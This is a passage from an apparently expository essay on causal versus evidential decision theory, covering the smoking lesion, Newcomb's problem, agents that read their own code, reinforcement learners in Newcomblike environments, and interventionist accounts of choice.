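Armendt drops both Joyce's requirement and Arntzenius's. On this view, CDT endorses whatever looks best on the agent's current beliefs, whenever deliberation stops. Egan takes the advice that suited Mary's initial beliefs and judges it by the beliefs she acquires one step later, when CDT would tell her to refrain. After one more step, CDT would again favor shooting, and Egan gives no reason for stopping in between. Armendt also notes that deliberation takes time and effort, so it can be rational to act before reaching the tie. Someone who can see that a tie is coming can just pick.

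### Is shooting ever acceptable?

All three responses leave Mary free to shoot in some circumstances, and Joyce expects some people to reject CDT for that alone. Joyce replies that the intuition against shooting may come from an attachment to the status quo, and changes the case so that Alfred is on his way to murder ten innocent people. Killing him would save them, while a miss would leave them dead and make life terrible for everyone else. The payoffs are now 0 for a hit, −10 for doing nothing and −40 for a miss. Each is ten points lower than in the original case, yet some people now feel less comfortable about not shooting.

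The intuition might also reflect caution about large losses. Solomon, in *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, uses the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory that rational people may give extra weight to bad results. Suppose, for example, that Mary squares the probability of hitting before using it. On her initial beliefs, shooting is then worth −30 + 0.8² × 40 = −4.4, so she refrains even if she reasons causally.

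But this caution doesn't make refraining stable. Once she is sure she will refrain, her probability of hitting rises to 97.3%, and shooting is worth about +7.9 even after the squaring. For Arntzenius's Johnny, no amount of caution would help, because if he is certain he won't press, he is also certain that pressing would be safe. Risk aversion may still explain why people feel that Mary and Paul should do nothing.

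Joyce's position is hardest to accept when the lesion almost completely determines the choice. In one version he considers, 99.9% of people with the lesion shoot, as do 0.1% of people without it. Almost everyone who shoots misses, and the average shooter loses nearly 30 points. Joyce still says that Mary may shoot, because almost everyone who refrains would have hit if they had shot. He suspects that people resist this because they can't imagine such an agent as free, and without freedom there is no decision to make.

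That is plausible at 99.9% but much less so at 69%, where nearly a third of the people who shoot hit their target and Mary seems as free as anyone. If the 69% figure holds for people who break the tie by picking, those who pick "shoot" will lose 17.7 points on average. Joyce can say that picking doesn't cause the lesion, but Mary can still see that picking "shoot" usually goes badly.

### Refraining and still smoking

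Egan wanted a theory on which the smoker may smoke but Mary should not shoot. An obvious approach is to keep the causal formula but use the probabilities Mary would have after learning which act she chooses. She would ask how likely it is that a shot would hit, given that she shoots.

Fusco proves in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory* that this amounts to EDT. If Mary does shoot, then "if she were to shoot, she would hit" is true exactly when she hits. So the probability of that conditional, given that she shoots, equals the probability of a hit given that she shoots, which is what EDT uses. The repair gives Egan the right answer about Mary, but it also implies that a smoker who knows only the population figures should abstain.

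*Egan and Agents* changes EDT as little as possible. It proposes a test for cases in which evidential reasoning would mislead the agent. In those cases, the agent gives the hidden fact the same probability whichever act they are considering. Someone whose craving for chocolate is an early symptom of a migraine may then eat the chocolate, since it is enjoyable whether or not a migraine is coming. Paul still uses ordinary EDT and does not press the button.

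Gallow's 2020 paper *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* starts from causal decision theory and separates news that the world is already good from news that the act would improve it. An agent should ignore the first kind, as causal theorists have always said, but count the second. Smoking improves the smoker's result by ten points whether we suppose that he smokes or that he abstains, so he smokes. If the 69% and 2.7% figures describe final choices, shooting would make things 17.7 points worse on the supposition that Mary shoots, while refraining would make things only 8.9 points worse on the supposition that she refrains, so she refrains.

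This gives Egan both answers he wanted, but it is open to a complaint Joyce makes about EDT. The comparison uses the beliefs of someone certain to shoot to evaluate shooting, and the beliefs of someone certain to refrain to evaluate refraining. Mary is certain of neither while she is deciding, and at least one of the two sets of beliefs must conflict with her own.

In *Smokers and psychos*, Ahmed (2010) doubts that any of this calls for a new theory, and argues that if Newcomb's problem and its relatives haven't already refuted CDT, Egan's cases don't refute it either. That seems right about an evidentialist's reasons for rejecting CDT, since in both kinds of case people who follow the causal advice can end up worse off than people who don't. But a causal theorist can defend taking both boxes by appealing to dominance, an argument that isn't available for shooting Alfred.

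## The letter to a predictable program: agents that can read their own code

Mary has to work out from her own inclinations whether she has the lesion, but an agent that is a computer program might be able to read its own source code, which contains its goals and its method of choosing. Reading the code could give the program the kind of evidence the smoker gets from noticing a craving, without the doubts about introspection that Lewis raised.

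Benya Fallenstein (2014) argues in *Exploiting EDT* that an AI system would know its own goals, including whether it valued smoking. Once it took that into account, EDT would give it the right advice in the smoking lesion problem. Fallenstein therefore looked for a case against EDT that still works when the agent has this self-knowledge.

### A $100 million email

A program that follows EDT trades on the stock market. It thinks there is a 0.4% chance that a company it has invested in has a hidden scandal, which would cost the program $150 million. A researcher can find out whether there is a scandal, and can predict the program's behavior extremely well by reading its code. The researcher wouldn't earn much by selling the program a warning, since even a warning that prevented the whole loss would be worth only $600,000 on average.

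Instead, the researcher drafts an email that asks for $100 million and explains the scheme. The researcher sends it only if there is no scandal and the program will pay, or if there is a scandal and the program won't pay. The program doesn't learn which of these is true.

An EDT agent that gets the email pays. It reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, while if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million.

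Suppose the researcher tries this on 1,000 programs that would pay and 1,000 that would refuse, and predicts them all correctly:

| Policy | Programs facing a scandal | Programs that get the email | Recipients facing a scandal | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 4 | 996 | 0 | $100.2 million |
| Refuse | 4 | 4 | 4 | $0.6 million |

Scandals are equally common in both groups, so paying doesn't prevent them. No hidden factor causes both the scandal and the refusal, the way the lesion was supposed to cause both cancer and smoking. The correlation appears only among programs that get the email, because the researcher uses both the scandal and the prediction to decide whom to email. The sample of gamblers who left the casino smiling was misleading for the same reason.

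The scheme works only if the researcher predicts very accurately. Suppose the researcher is right 99% of the time, whatever the program does and whether or not there is a scandal. Of 100,000 programs that would refuse, 400 face a scandal, and 396 of these get the email. But the researcher also wrongly expects 996 of the others to pay, and emails them too. Only 28% of the refusers who get the email face a scandal. An EDT agent therefore refuses, because refusing costs about $43 million on average, which is less than paying. To collect the money, the researcher needs an accuracy of about 99.8%, compared with 50.05% in Newcomb's problem.

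In the comments on the post, the decision theorist Abram Demski points out that if the program learned of the plan in advance, it would avoid taking part by sending the researcher's emails to its spam folder. Fallenstein agrees and compares the program to a CDT agent who is about to face Newcomb's problem. Before the predictor has made its prediction, that agent would gladly pay for a potion that made it unable to lift more than one box.

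### Does the program know what it will do?

Demski also tries the tickle defense. Suppose Fallenstein is right that the program pays. The program can follow Fallenstein's argument too, so it knows that it is the kind of program that pays and that the researcher has predicted this. The email then shows there is no scandal. If the program imagines refusing, it still thinks the researcher expected it to pay, so it sees no added risk of a scandal and keeps its $100 million, which contradicts the assumption that it pays.

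Refusing leads to no such contradiction. A program that knows it will refuse takes the email as proof of a scandal, and paying would only raise its loss from $150 million to $250 million. Refusing is therefore ratifiable, unlike paying.

Demski finds the defense implausible as it stands. When the program imagines refusing, it may have to imagine that the argument for paying is wrong. In that case, the researcher would have known this too, and would have sent the email because of a scandal. The program's code allows only one of the two acts, so the advice depends on how the program imagines the logically impossible one.

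Demski then describes a program for which the defense fails. The program has a full description of its own code, and it assigns probabilities to mathematical statements it hasn't proved or refuted, including statements about what the code will do. Under its "chicken rule", if it can prove that it will take some act, it takes a different one. Otherwise it takes the act with the highest evidential value.

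The rule, though it looks perverse, solves a problem for agents that know their own code. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains that a standard Bayesian agent assigns probability 1 to every logical truth, so if it knows its own code, it should know its own act. The alternatives then have probability zero, and EDT can't evaluate them. Eells's fully self-aware agent had the same difficulty. A program that would act against any proof of its own act can't find such a proof if its methods of proof are sound, so both acts stay open as far as it can tell.

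The tickle defense started from the program's knowledge that it pays. A program with the chicken rule can't know this, because it can't rule out that something will trigger the rule. If it could, it could prove that it pays, and the rule would then make it refuse. It still knows that the researcher predicts correctly, so it concludes that there will be a scandal if and only if it refuses, and it pays.

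However, a program that is uncertain about its own act won't necessarily pay. As with the Newcomb player who wonders only whether their hand will slip, an act caused by a random fault that the researcher can't foresee would give no evidence about the researcher's prediction, so EDT would favor refusing.

But the code by itself is an incomplete tickle. Demski's program can have every line of its code and still be unsure what it will conclude, while the researcher has already followed the program's reasoning to the end. The program would need to know its conclusion to be sure of the researcher's prediction, and the chicken rule keeps it from knowing that before it acts.

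### Robots that don't know what they like

Demski's *Smoking Lesion Steelman* considers programs with much less self-knowledge. Demski thinks the original smoking case is badly posed because it assumes that people with the lesion smoke more often, which is false if they all follow EDT and EDT tells them to abstain. To repair the case, Demski imagines robots that don't know their own goals.

Half of the robots are smoke-lovers, which gain 10 points from smoking. The other half lose 1 point if they smoke, the expense of getting something to smoke. A hunter has the serial numbers of all the smoke-lovers and destroys every one of them, whether or not it smokes. A destroyed robot loses 100 points. The robots know all this, but they don't know which kind they are. One part of each robot holds its beliefs, and another part combines those beliefs with the robot's goals to score each act. The first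 part has no access to the goals or the scoring. Demski concedes that this is a bad design, but he thinks it is a realistic extrapolation from existing AI systems and a fair model of some human ignorance.

If all the smoke-lovers smoked, smoking would be a sign of being on the hunter's list, and under EDT they would abstain. If robots smoked only in occasional random trials, smoking would be no evidence, and the smoke-lovers would smoke. A commenter calculated that they end up between these extremes, smoking about 1.5 times as often as the other robots when there are equal numbers of each kind. If the others smoke in 0.1% of cases, smoke-lovers smoke in 0.15%. Smoke-lovers then make up 60% of the robots that smoke and about 50% of those that abstain, so a smoke-lover scores smoking at 10 − 60 = −50 and abstaining at −50.

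The smoke-lovers therefore almost always give up 10 points without making themselves any safer. A CDT agent with the same goals would smoke. An EDT agent could deal with the email by choosing a policy before it arrived, but Demski argues that this doesn't help the robots, because they have no useful earlier position, with less information, from which to choose.

If a smoke-loving robot can read its own goals, the tickle defense works again. The robot knows the hunter will destroy it, so smoking is worth −90 and abstaining −100, and EDT recommends smoking. Partial knowledge helps less than one might expect. Suppose the robots run a self-test, and 95% of those that get a certain result are smoke-lovers. By the commenter's formula, the smoke-lovers with that result smoke with probability 10 − 9/0.95, or about 53%. If the figure is 99%, they smoke about 91% of the time, and if it is below 90%,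 they hardly ever smoke.

Johannes Treutlein replied that this kind of ignorance can mislead CDT too. In Treutlein's version, the robots don't mind dying. Smoking makes a smoke-lover happy but then terribly sick, so it is worth 10 points to one that the hunter destroys and −90 to one that survives. Other robots never have a reason to smoke. A smoke-lover that follows CDT gives itself a 50% chance of being on the list, values smoking at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40, and abstains. One that follows EDT takes smoking as proof that it is a smoke-lover and therefore on the list, so it values smoking at 10 and rightly smokes.

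Treutlein blames the way the robots calculate, which scores results by their actual goals but uses probabilities that ignore those goals. A robot that was consistently unsure of its goals would average over both possibilities. Both kinds of robot would then do the same calculation and make the same choice, so the choice would not be evidence of which kind a robot was. With Demski's payoffs, smoking would be worth (−90 − 1)/2 = −45.5 and abstaining −50, so every robot would smoke, including those that don't enjoy it.

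Another commenter defended CDT by retelling Treutlein's case with a magic sword that rewards good people and torments evil ones. People who can't tell which kind they are shouldn't pick it up if half of them are evil. But a person who imagined wielding the sword might get a "warm fuzzy feeling" that an evil person wouldn't get, and could pick it up safely. This feeling is a tickle in the original sense. A robot would have an equivalent if the part that holds its beliefs had access to even one of the scores.

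A further comment generalizes this. If an agent can see its internal states just before it starts calculating, nothing else influences the result, so CDT and EDT should agree. Demski calls this plausible but not obvious, because nobody has a good account of causal diagrams for logical facts. That matters for the email, because the program can inspect its own states, but the researcher's prediction still depends on the result of a calculation the program hasn't finished.

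### Learning by trial and error

A program can also learn from experience how its acts turn out, without examining its code. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied such programs in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021). Each program keeps a running estimate of the reward from each act and increasingly chooses the act with the highest estimate. In the environments studied, the reward depends on both the act and the program's policy, which is its probability of taking each act.

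They give the example of self-driving cars. A company might test careful driving on randomly chosen days and find that it prevents accidents and adds little travel time. But once the cars are known for always driving carefully, other drivers cut in front of them, and trips take much longer. As with the casino camera, the results of the randomized test don't hold for a settled policy.

In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor responds to the program's probability p of taking one box. Taking one box pays 10p on average and taking both pays 10p + 5. The program's overall average is

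p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

so the best policy is always to take one box, for an average of 10. But at any given p, the program finds that taking both pays 5 more. It therefore takes both more often, the predictor responds, and the program ends up with an average of 5.

Bell and colleagues prove a general theorem about such learners. Suppose the estimates become accurate whenever the policy settles down, and the program eventually almost always takes an act with the highest estimate. If its policy converges to π, then

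π(a) > 0 only if a maximizes E[reward | a, π]

Every act that the final policy sometimes takes must be the best available given that policy, because if another act were better, the program would eventually learn to take it. This condition is ratifiability, with the policy as the decision and each act as a random draw from it. The program can therefore reach the ratificationist's answer without reasoning about itself.

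The result depends on the predictor responding to the policy. Bell and colleagues note that in most versions of Newcomb's problem, the predictor foresees the act itself with fixed accuracy. If that predictor is reliable, the program earns far more on average when it takes one box, so the same kind of learner would learn to take one box. This predictor, like the forecaster, foresees random variation in what the program does, while one that responds to the policy, like the scanner, does not.

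Bell and colleagues prove that a ratifiable policy always exists if rewards vary continuously with the policy, but this doesn't guarantee that a learner will settle on any policy. In their symmetric version of Death in Damascus, surviving is worth 10 and travel is free. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with probability one half, which is also the best policy and gives an average reward of 5. A common type of learner takes the act with the highest estimated reward, except in random trials that become rarer over time. It always strongly favors one city, so it can't converge to an even mixture. Even if the learner ends up spending half its days in each city, Death can predict which one it currently favors, so the learner's average reward falls toward zero.

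Another type of learner gives higher-scoring acts a higher probability and strengthens this preference over time. In simulations of a version where dying in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0, it reliably learned the ratifiable policy of going to Aleppo two times in three, as long as its preference strengthened slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues also constructed the Repellor Problem, which has three acts and whose only ratifiable policy is to choose all three equally often. Whenever such a learner gets close to that policy, its experience tends to push it away, and they prove that it almost surely never settles. They suspect that the same happens in rock-paper-scissors when a loss is ten times as bad as a win is good. In their simulations of that game, learners that mostly took the best-looking act kept switching between acts, in cycles that grew longer and longer.

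*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* (2025) proves that learners using Thompson sampling, the method from the casino simulations, converge to approximate Nash equilibria in any unknown computable environment they share with other such agents. In a Nash equilibrium, no player would gain by being the only one to change strategy. Bell and colleagues point out that this condition coincides with ratifiability when a player in a symmetric game faces an opponent with the same policy. If two identical programs face the like-minded prisoners' choice once, the only ratifiable policy is to confess, which gets them four years each, while silence would have got them one year each.

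## Causal, evidential or something else?

The intent-conditioned rule has given the same answer as EDT in some cases and as CDT in others. In Newcomb's problem, for example, its answer matched an introspective evidentialist's for the scanner but not for the forecaster. Comparing the formulas shows when the rules give the same answer and why they sometimes don't.

### Three formulas for one urge

Someone who has noticed an inclination i can calculate the value of an act a in any of these ways:

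Intent-conditioned rule: E[Y_a | I = i]

EDT after introspection: E[Y | A = a, I = i]

CDT after introspection: Σ P(K | I = i) × E[Y_a | K], summed over every K

Here K is one of Lewis's dependency hypotheses about what the acts would cause. In the nap case there are two, one in which the person carries the virus and one in which they don't.

Probability theory lets us break up the first formula by K as well:

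E[Y_a | I = i] = Σ P(K | I = i) × E[Y_a | K, I = i]

This differs from CDT's formula only in the last term, which still includes the inclination. If the outcome depends only on the act and K, the last terms are equal, so the two rules give every act the same value. In one version of the Sunday story, naps help carriers and hurt everyone else. A drowsy person has an 80% chance of carrying the virus, so CDT values napping at 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 80 = 40 and staying up at 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 100 = 28. These are also the averages for the 20 people who were about to nap.

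The condition fails if the hypotheses are too coarse. Suppose the drowsy person is certain of a single hypothesis, "one person in five carries the virus". Feeling drowsy can't change the probability of that hypothesis, so the formula gives the population averages, 70 for napping and 82 for staying up. CDT therefore reduces to the population-level causal rule when its hypotheses describe the population but not the agent.

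EDT's formula reaches the same value as the intent-conditioned rule in two steps:

E[Y | A = a, I = i] = E[Y_a | A = a, I = i] = E[Y_a | I = i]

The first step is always valid, because Y_a is the outcome for people who do a. The second is valid if, among people with the same inclination, those who do a would get the same average result from doing a as those who don't.

The telephone that rang for all 20 drowsy people shows what happens otherwise. Carriers were more likely to let it ring, and 13 people napped in all. With the payoffs above, the values are:

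| Rule | Napping | Staying up | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population-level causal rule | 70 | 82 | Stay up |
| Intent-conditioned rule | 40 | 28 | Nap |
| CDT after introspection | 40 | 28 | Nap |
| EDT after introspection | 33.8 | 48.6 | Stay up |

All four rules agree about what a nap does for a carrier and for a non-carrier, and differ only in how much weight they give each possibility. After introspection, CDT uses an 80% probability of having the virus for both acts, whereas EDT uses 92% for napping and 57% for staying up.

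We can also calculate how far apart EDT and the intent-conditioned rule are:

E[Y | A = a, I = i] − E[Y_a | I = i] = P(A ≠ a | I = i) × (E[Y_a | A = a, I = i] − E[Y_a | A ≠ a, I = i])

For staying up, this is 0.65 × (48.6 − 16.9), or about 20.6 points, where 0.65 is the probability of doing something else. As an agent becomes surer of one act, this probability approaches 0 for that act, so EDT's value for it approaches the causal value, even if the act is still evidence about the hidden factor. But for the other act, the probability approaches 1, so EDT's value can remain far from the causal value. The two theories can therefore agree on the value of the act a person is about to perform and still disagree about whether to perform it.

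Noticing an urge can create a new correlation. In *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*, Reuben Stern describes Fiona, who eats lunch and dinner at unrelated restaurants. Before she gets food poisoning, learning whether lunch was contaminated wouldn't help her judge whether dinner was. Once she has it, learning that lunch was fine makes it more likely that dinner was contaminated.

An inclination with two causes can work like Fiona's illness. Suppose 20 of 100 people carry the virus, and half of the carriers and half of the others went to bed late. Either the virus or a late night is enough to make a person drowsy, so 60 people are drowsy. The virus affects the act only through drowsiness, but a late night also makes people more determined to nap. Of the 50 people who went to bed late, 45 nap, as do 5 of the 10 who are drowsy only because of the virus. Among drowsy people, 14 of the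 50 who nap are carriers (28%), compared with 6 of the 10 who don't nap (60%).

So even if the virus has no separate influence on the act, the act can still be evidence about the virus once the inclination is known. Here a fuller tickle solves the problem, because once people also take into account whether they went to bed late, they learn nothing more about the virus from napping or staying up.

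### Evidence first, then effects

The formulas support classifying the rule as compatible with causal decision theory (CDT). An agent who follows it learns from the inclination as from any other evidence, then keeps the resulting beliefs fixed while comparing what the acts would cause. A causal decision theorist can accept both steps, since CDT doesn't require agents to ignore a symptom. The rule conflicts with the population-level causal rule, and so with Sjölander's narrow reading of CDT, but not with CDT applied to everything the agent knows.

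The last phrase matters because the agent may know more than their own inclination. If a drowsy person hears the telephone and notices an odd reluctance to get up, CDT counts the reluctance as evidence too, but the published rule leaves it out because it groups people only by intention. Joyce's version of CDT differed from the rule in Mary's case for the same reason, since finding an act attractive was further evidence about the lesion. The rule can include the new evidence e by using E[Y_a | I = i, e], but then someone has to collect data on people who share both the inclination and e.

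One can also argue that the procedure is evidential. Huber's *Intervening is Conditioning* shows how to obtain the probabilities that follow an intervention using only conditional probabilities. For each possible state of the background factors, one takes the probability of the outcome given that state and the act, then averages the results, weighting each by the state's probability before the act. Huber argues that an agent who brings about an act knows more than that the act occurs, and that at least one version of CDT is therefore a form of EDT that respects the agent's total evidence.

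This works mathematically, but it shifts the disagreement to whether the probability should depend on the act. For the people who heard the telephone, Huber's average uses the same probability for both acts, so it recommends a nap. An evidentialist who lets the probability vary with the act will reject that advice, whatever the procedure is called.

### Counterfactual or covariate?

Pearl and his colleagues classify the rule differently, using three layers of causal questions known as the Pearl causal hierarchy. The first layer is about seeing, as in P(y | x), and the second is about doing, as in P(y | do(x)). The third is about imagining, as in the question of whether a person's headache would have gone away without the aspirin. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) places the distribution that the intent-conditioned rule uses in the third layer. This distribution, written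 P(Y_x | X = x'), describes outcomes under an imposed act x among people who naturally choose x'.

In Bareinboim and colleagues' formal definition, a counterfactual distribution can join variables from different versions of a model. In this notation, the natural choice comes from the version in which nobody intervenes, and the outcome from the version in which somebody imposes x.

The strongest reason for calling the quantity irreducibly counterfactual is that data from the first two layers may not determine it. In the casino with four machines, gamblers did best on the machine numbered one higher than the one they wanted. In a mirror-image casino, the best machine would be numbered one lower. The win rate for people who play as they please would be the same in both casinos, and so would the win rate for people whom inspectors assign to machines at random. Someone with only those results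 therefore couldn't tell whether to move one machine up or down.

But experiments can still measure some third-layer quantities. Raghavan and Bareinboim quote Dawid's 2000 remark that "by definition, one can never observe" counterfactuals, and then prove which of them researchers can sample. They make the usual assumption that nobody can go back and try a different act under the same conditions.

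They show that, given the finest possible experimental control, researchers can sample a distribution if and only if doing so never requires observing the same variable under two different conditions in the same person. The joint distribution of Y_a and the natural choice passes this test because sampling it requires only one choice and one outcome from each person. The joint distribution of Y_a and Y_b fails because it requires two outcomes from the same person. The distribution of whether people who recovered after choosing a treatment would have recovered without it also fails.

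The test allows conflicting conditions for different variables. In one example from *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2026), a college uses one program to screen applicants for admission and another for scholarships. Researchers can send both programs the same application, except that the name on the first copy suggests one race and the name on the second suggests another. They can then observe both decisions, even though no actual applicant would present both names. Raghavan and Bareinboim go on to study which other counterfactual quantities can be worked out from samples like these.

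Dawid and Senn reach the intent-conditioned quantity without counterfactuals. With X* for the intended treatment and X for the imposed one, they write the probability of recovery as

P(Y = 1 | X* = i, X ← a)

where the arrow marks an imposed treatment. They doubt that a patient even has a pair of potential outcomes unless the world is fully deterministic, and argue that such pairs wouldn't help a doctor who doesn't know them.

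Dawid and Senn mainly object to basing decisions on what would happen to the same person both with and without treatment. In an example from Mueller and Pearl, 49% of men would recover only with treatment and 21% only without it. A doctor who doesn't know what a man wants might give harm three times the weight of benefit, and so leave him untreated, since 3 × 21 is more than 49. If doctors did this for every man, 21% would recover instead of 49%. An advocate could reply that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, but they find it hard to see how a policy with fewer recoveries could be ethical.

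The intent-conditioned rule avoids this dispute because it doesn't use the joint distribution of Y_a and Y_b. It uses only the average outcome for each act among people who share an inclination, and researchers on both sides would calculate the same average. Whether this quantity is counterfactual depends on the causal diagram. If a single variable represents both the inclination and the act, it has to take its natural value and an imposed value at once, which puts the quantity in the third layer. If the inclination and the act are separate variables, as in U → I → A → Y, the quantity is E[Y | do(a), I = i], which is in the second layer.

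The covariate reading seems better for explaining the rule, because the inclination is a fact about the agent before the act. The counterfactual reading is more useful when nobody recorded the inclination and researchers have to infer it from what people did.

Raghavan and Bareinboim would resist this conclusion. They describe a woman who wants to limit her time on a social media platform that may be exploiting her habits. Each evening she chooses between her computer and her phone. She stays within her limit on 65% of evenings if she follows her inclination, 70% if she picks a device at random, and 75% if she uses the intent-conditioned rule. She can reach 80% by noting her inclination, logging in on a random device to see which advertisement appears, and then deciding which device to use that evening. They say her choice is not just a contextual bandit problem, and a learner that treated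 it as one did much worse in their simulations.

Even so, the improvement from 75% to 80% comes from one more piece of evidence she gets before her final choice. A learner that recorded her inclination, the device she used to check, and the advertisement as separate facts would seem to have what it needs. The theory is valuable for showing that she can collect these facts on the same evening, and for proving that no better strategy exists for problems of this form.

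### Is overriding an urge an intervention?

Glymour and Meek, in *Conditioning and Intervening*, proposed in 1994 that much of the dispute between EDT and CDT is about whether an agent's deciding on an act is the same as someone imposing it, as in the formula for the rule. On their view, both schools can use Jeffrey's evidential formula. An evidentialist puts in the probability of each state given the act, while a causal theorist puts in its probability given an intervention that brings the act about. In a passage that Stern quotes in *Decision and Intervention*, they locate the difference in "the causal processes at work in the context of decision making", not in norms of choice.

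An intervention, in this technical sense, is a cause from outside the diagram that fixes what the agent does. The proposal relies on the causal Markov condition, which implies that two variables are independent unless one causes the other, they share a cause, or somebody has already taken account of a common effect, as Fiona did. An intervention on the nap has no causal connection with the virus. So if drowsy people see their choices as interventions, napping gives them no evidence about whether they are carriers, and EDT recommends what CDT does.

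Some overrides are clearly interventions, such as the telephone call that went to a random half of the drowsy people and kept them up. Getting up was not an intervention when the telephone rang for everyone and the virus influenced who answered. An override that comes from reasoning may or may not be an intervention, depending on whether the hidden factor also affects the reasoning.

Stern (2019) points out that Glymour and Meek take no position on whether agents should see themselves as intervening. Suppose a drowsy person isn't sure whether they are intervening and averages the two sets of values in the table, giving both acts the same chance of being interventions. They should then nap only if that chance is above 55%. A causal theorist will find this odd, because regardless of how the decision came about, a nap adds 20 points for a carrier and subtracts 20 for anyone else.

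In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has been right about nearly everyone, which is evidence that the players are not intervening. In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern replies for the causal theorist that players should be confident they are not intervening, but should still choose as if they were. His reason is that standards of rational choice apply only to genuine choices, and genuine choices are interventions. This makes causal and evidential decision theory compatible, but only by setting aside the situation the players think they are in.

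In *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions*, Schwarz objects that a real choice need not be an intervention. Suppose a Newcomb player's dispositions completely determine the player's act, and the predictor makes mistakes only because it reads those dispositions imperfectly. Nothing outside the causal diagram affects the act, so no intervention is possible. Yet the player still has to choose, as would a robot whose program determined its act. Schwarz sees no reason why decision theory should require a stronger kind of freedom.

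Allowing outside influences creates a different problem. If random electrical fluctuations in the player's muscles sometimes make the player take one box, those fluctuations are interventions in the technical sense. But the player doesn't control them, and they don't respond to the player's reasons, so it would be strange to decide whether to take one box based on the value of taking it because of a twitch.

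Both objections apply to overriding an urge. An agent may resist a craving because their training and character determine that they will, and this involves no intervention. A muscle spasm that stops their hand is an intervention but not a decision.

### When the causal facts are uncertain

Even if every choice is an intervention, an agent can still rationally treat a choice as evidence about something the choice doesn't influence. Stern illustrates this with two weather forecasters who treat rain in New Orleans and bad air in Shanghai as independent. One gives each event an 80% chance, and the other gives each 40%. Someone who thinks the forecasters are equally likely to be right starts with a 60% probability of bad air. Seeing rain in New Orleans makes the first forecaster more likely to be right, which raises that probability to about 67%, even though the rain has no effect on Shanghai's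 air.

Schwarz works through a similar case for choices. An agent gives equal credence to two hypotheses. On one, the chance of intervening to smoke and the chance of cancer are both 90%. On the other, both are 10%. Smoking and cancer are independent under each hypothesis. But if the agent smokes, the first hypothesis becomes 90% likely, and the probability of cancer rises from 50% to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. If the agent abstains, it falls to 18%. An agent who uses these figures in Jeffrey's formula may give up smoking to avoid cancer, even though smoking doesn't cause it.

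The causal Markov condition restricts the objective chances within each hypothesis, but a choice can still be evidence about which hypothesis is true. Stern's *Interventionist decision theory* (2017) had offered a remedy, which treats causal models as Lewis's dependency hypotheses. An agent calculates the value of an intervention within each model, then averages these values, weighting each model by its probability before the choice. Smoking then leaves the probability of cancer at 50%. This is CDT's formula from the start of this section, apart from the updating on the inclination.

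Schwarz thinks the remedy makes interventions redundant. If the hypotheses in Newcomb's problem are that the opaque box is full and that it is empty, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more under each. Keeping the probabilities of the hypotheses fixed is enough to get CDT's advice, whether or not the player is intervening. Likewise, once we know whether a person is a carrier, napping has the same value however they came to do it.

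In a follow-up post, however, Schwarz argues that ordinary causal models don't divide the possibilities this finely. If the player knows the predictor's success rate, a single model may cover both possible contents of the box. Within that model, the choice is still correlated with the prediction unless the choice is an intervention, which the player should doubt. So an agent can do without interventions only if its hypotheses separate the cases that matter, just as CDT matched the intent-conditioned rule only when its hypotheses separated carriers from non-carriers.

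Stern now thinks that restricting what counts as a genuine choice may rescue Glymour and Meek's idea. Under "chance transparency", an agent who makes a genuine choice must be certain of the chance of choosing each option. All the hypotheses the agent considers then give a particular act the same chance, so performing it can't be evidence for one hypothesis over another. For example, if both of Schwarz's hypotheses put the chance of smoking at 90%, smoking leaves the probability of cancer at 50%.

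Transparency doesn't help when the agent has evidence about the result of the choice. In Stern's birthweight problem, an oracle tells a pregnant woman that her baby will be underweight. An underweight baby has better prospects if the cause is smoking rather than a genetic condition. Smoking would be good news about the baby's genes, even if she is intervening and knows all the chances, because she already knows that the baby will be underweight, which either smoking or the condition could cause. To exclude such cases, Stern considers a stronger requirement, "chance indifference", under which every option in a genuine choice has the same chance.

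This requirement is hard to meet for someone with a strong inclination. In the original smoking example, people with the craving smoked 90% of the time. Under chance indifference, that rate is enough to show they weren't making a genuine choice, so the theory would have no advice for most people who want to know whether to trust an urge. In *Correlation, Causation, and Choice* (2026), Stern doesn't claim that the requirement is true, and allows that critics may find it too demanding and that their response could be the start of an argument against CDT's advice.

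Transparency is closer to the tickle defense. In the original smoking example, an agent who noticed the craving could be certain of the chance of smoking, because that chance was the same with or without the lesion. In the leaky version, the chance depended on the lesion, so the agent couldn't be certain of it without knowing whether they had the lesion.

The intent-conditioned rule can make sense even if some overrides aren't interventions, but only if people who override an urge by reasoning get the same results, on average, as people whose urge a coin flip overrode in an experiment. That assumption is reasonable in the original casino, where the payouts are already fixed, but not in the one where a camera predicts the gambler's reasoning.
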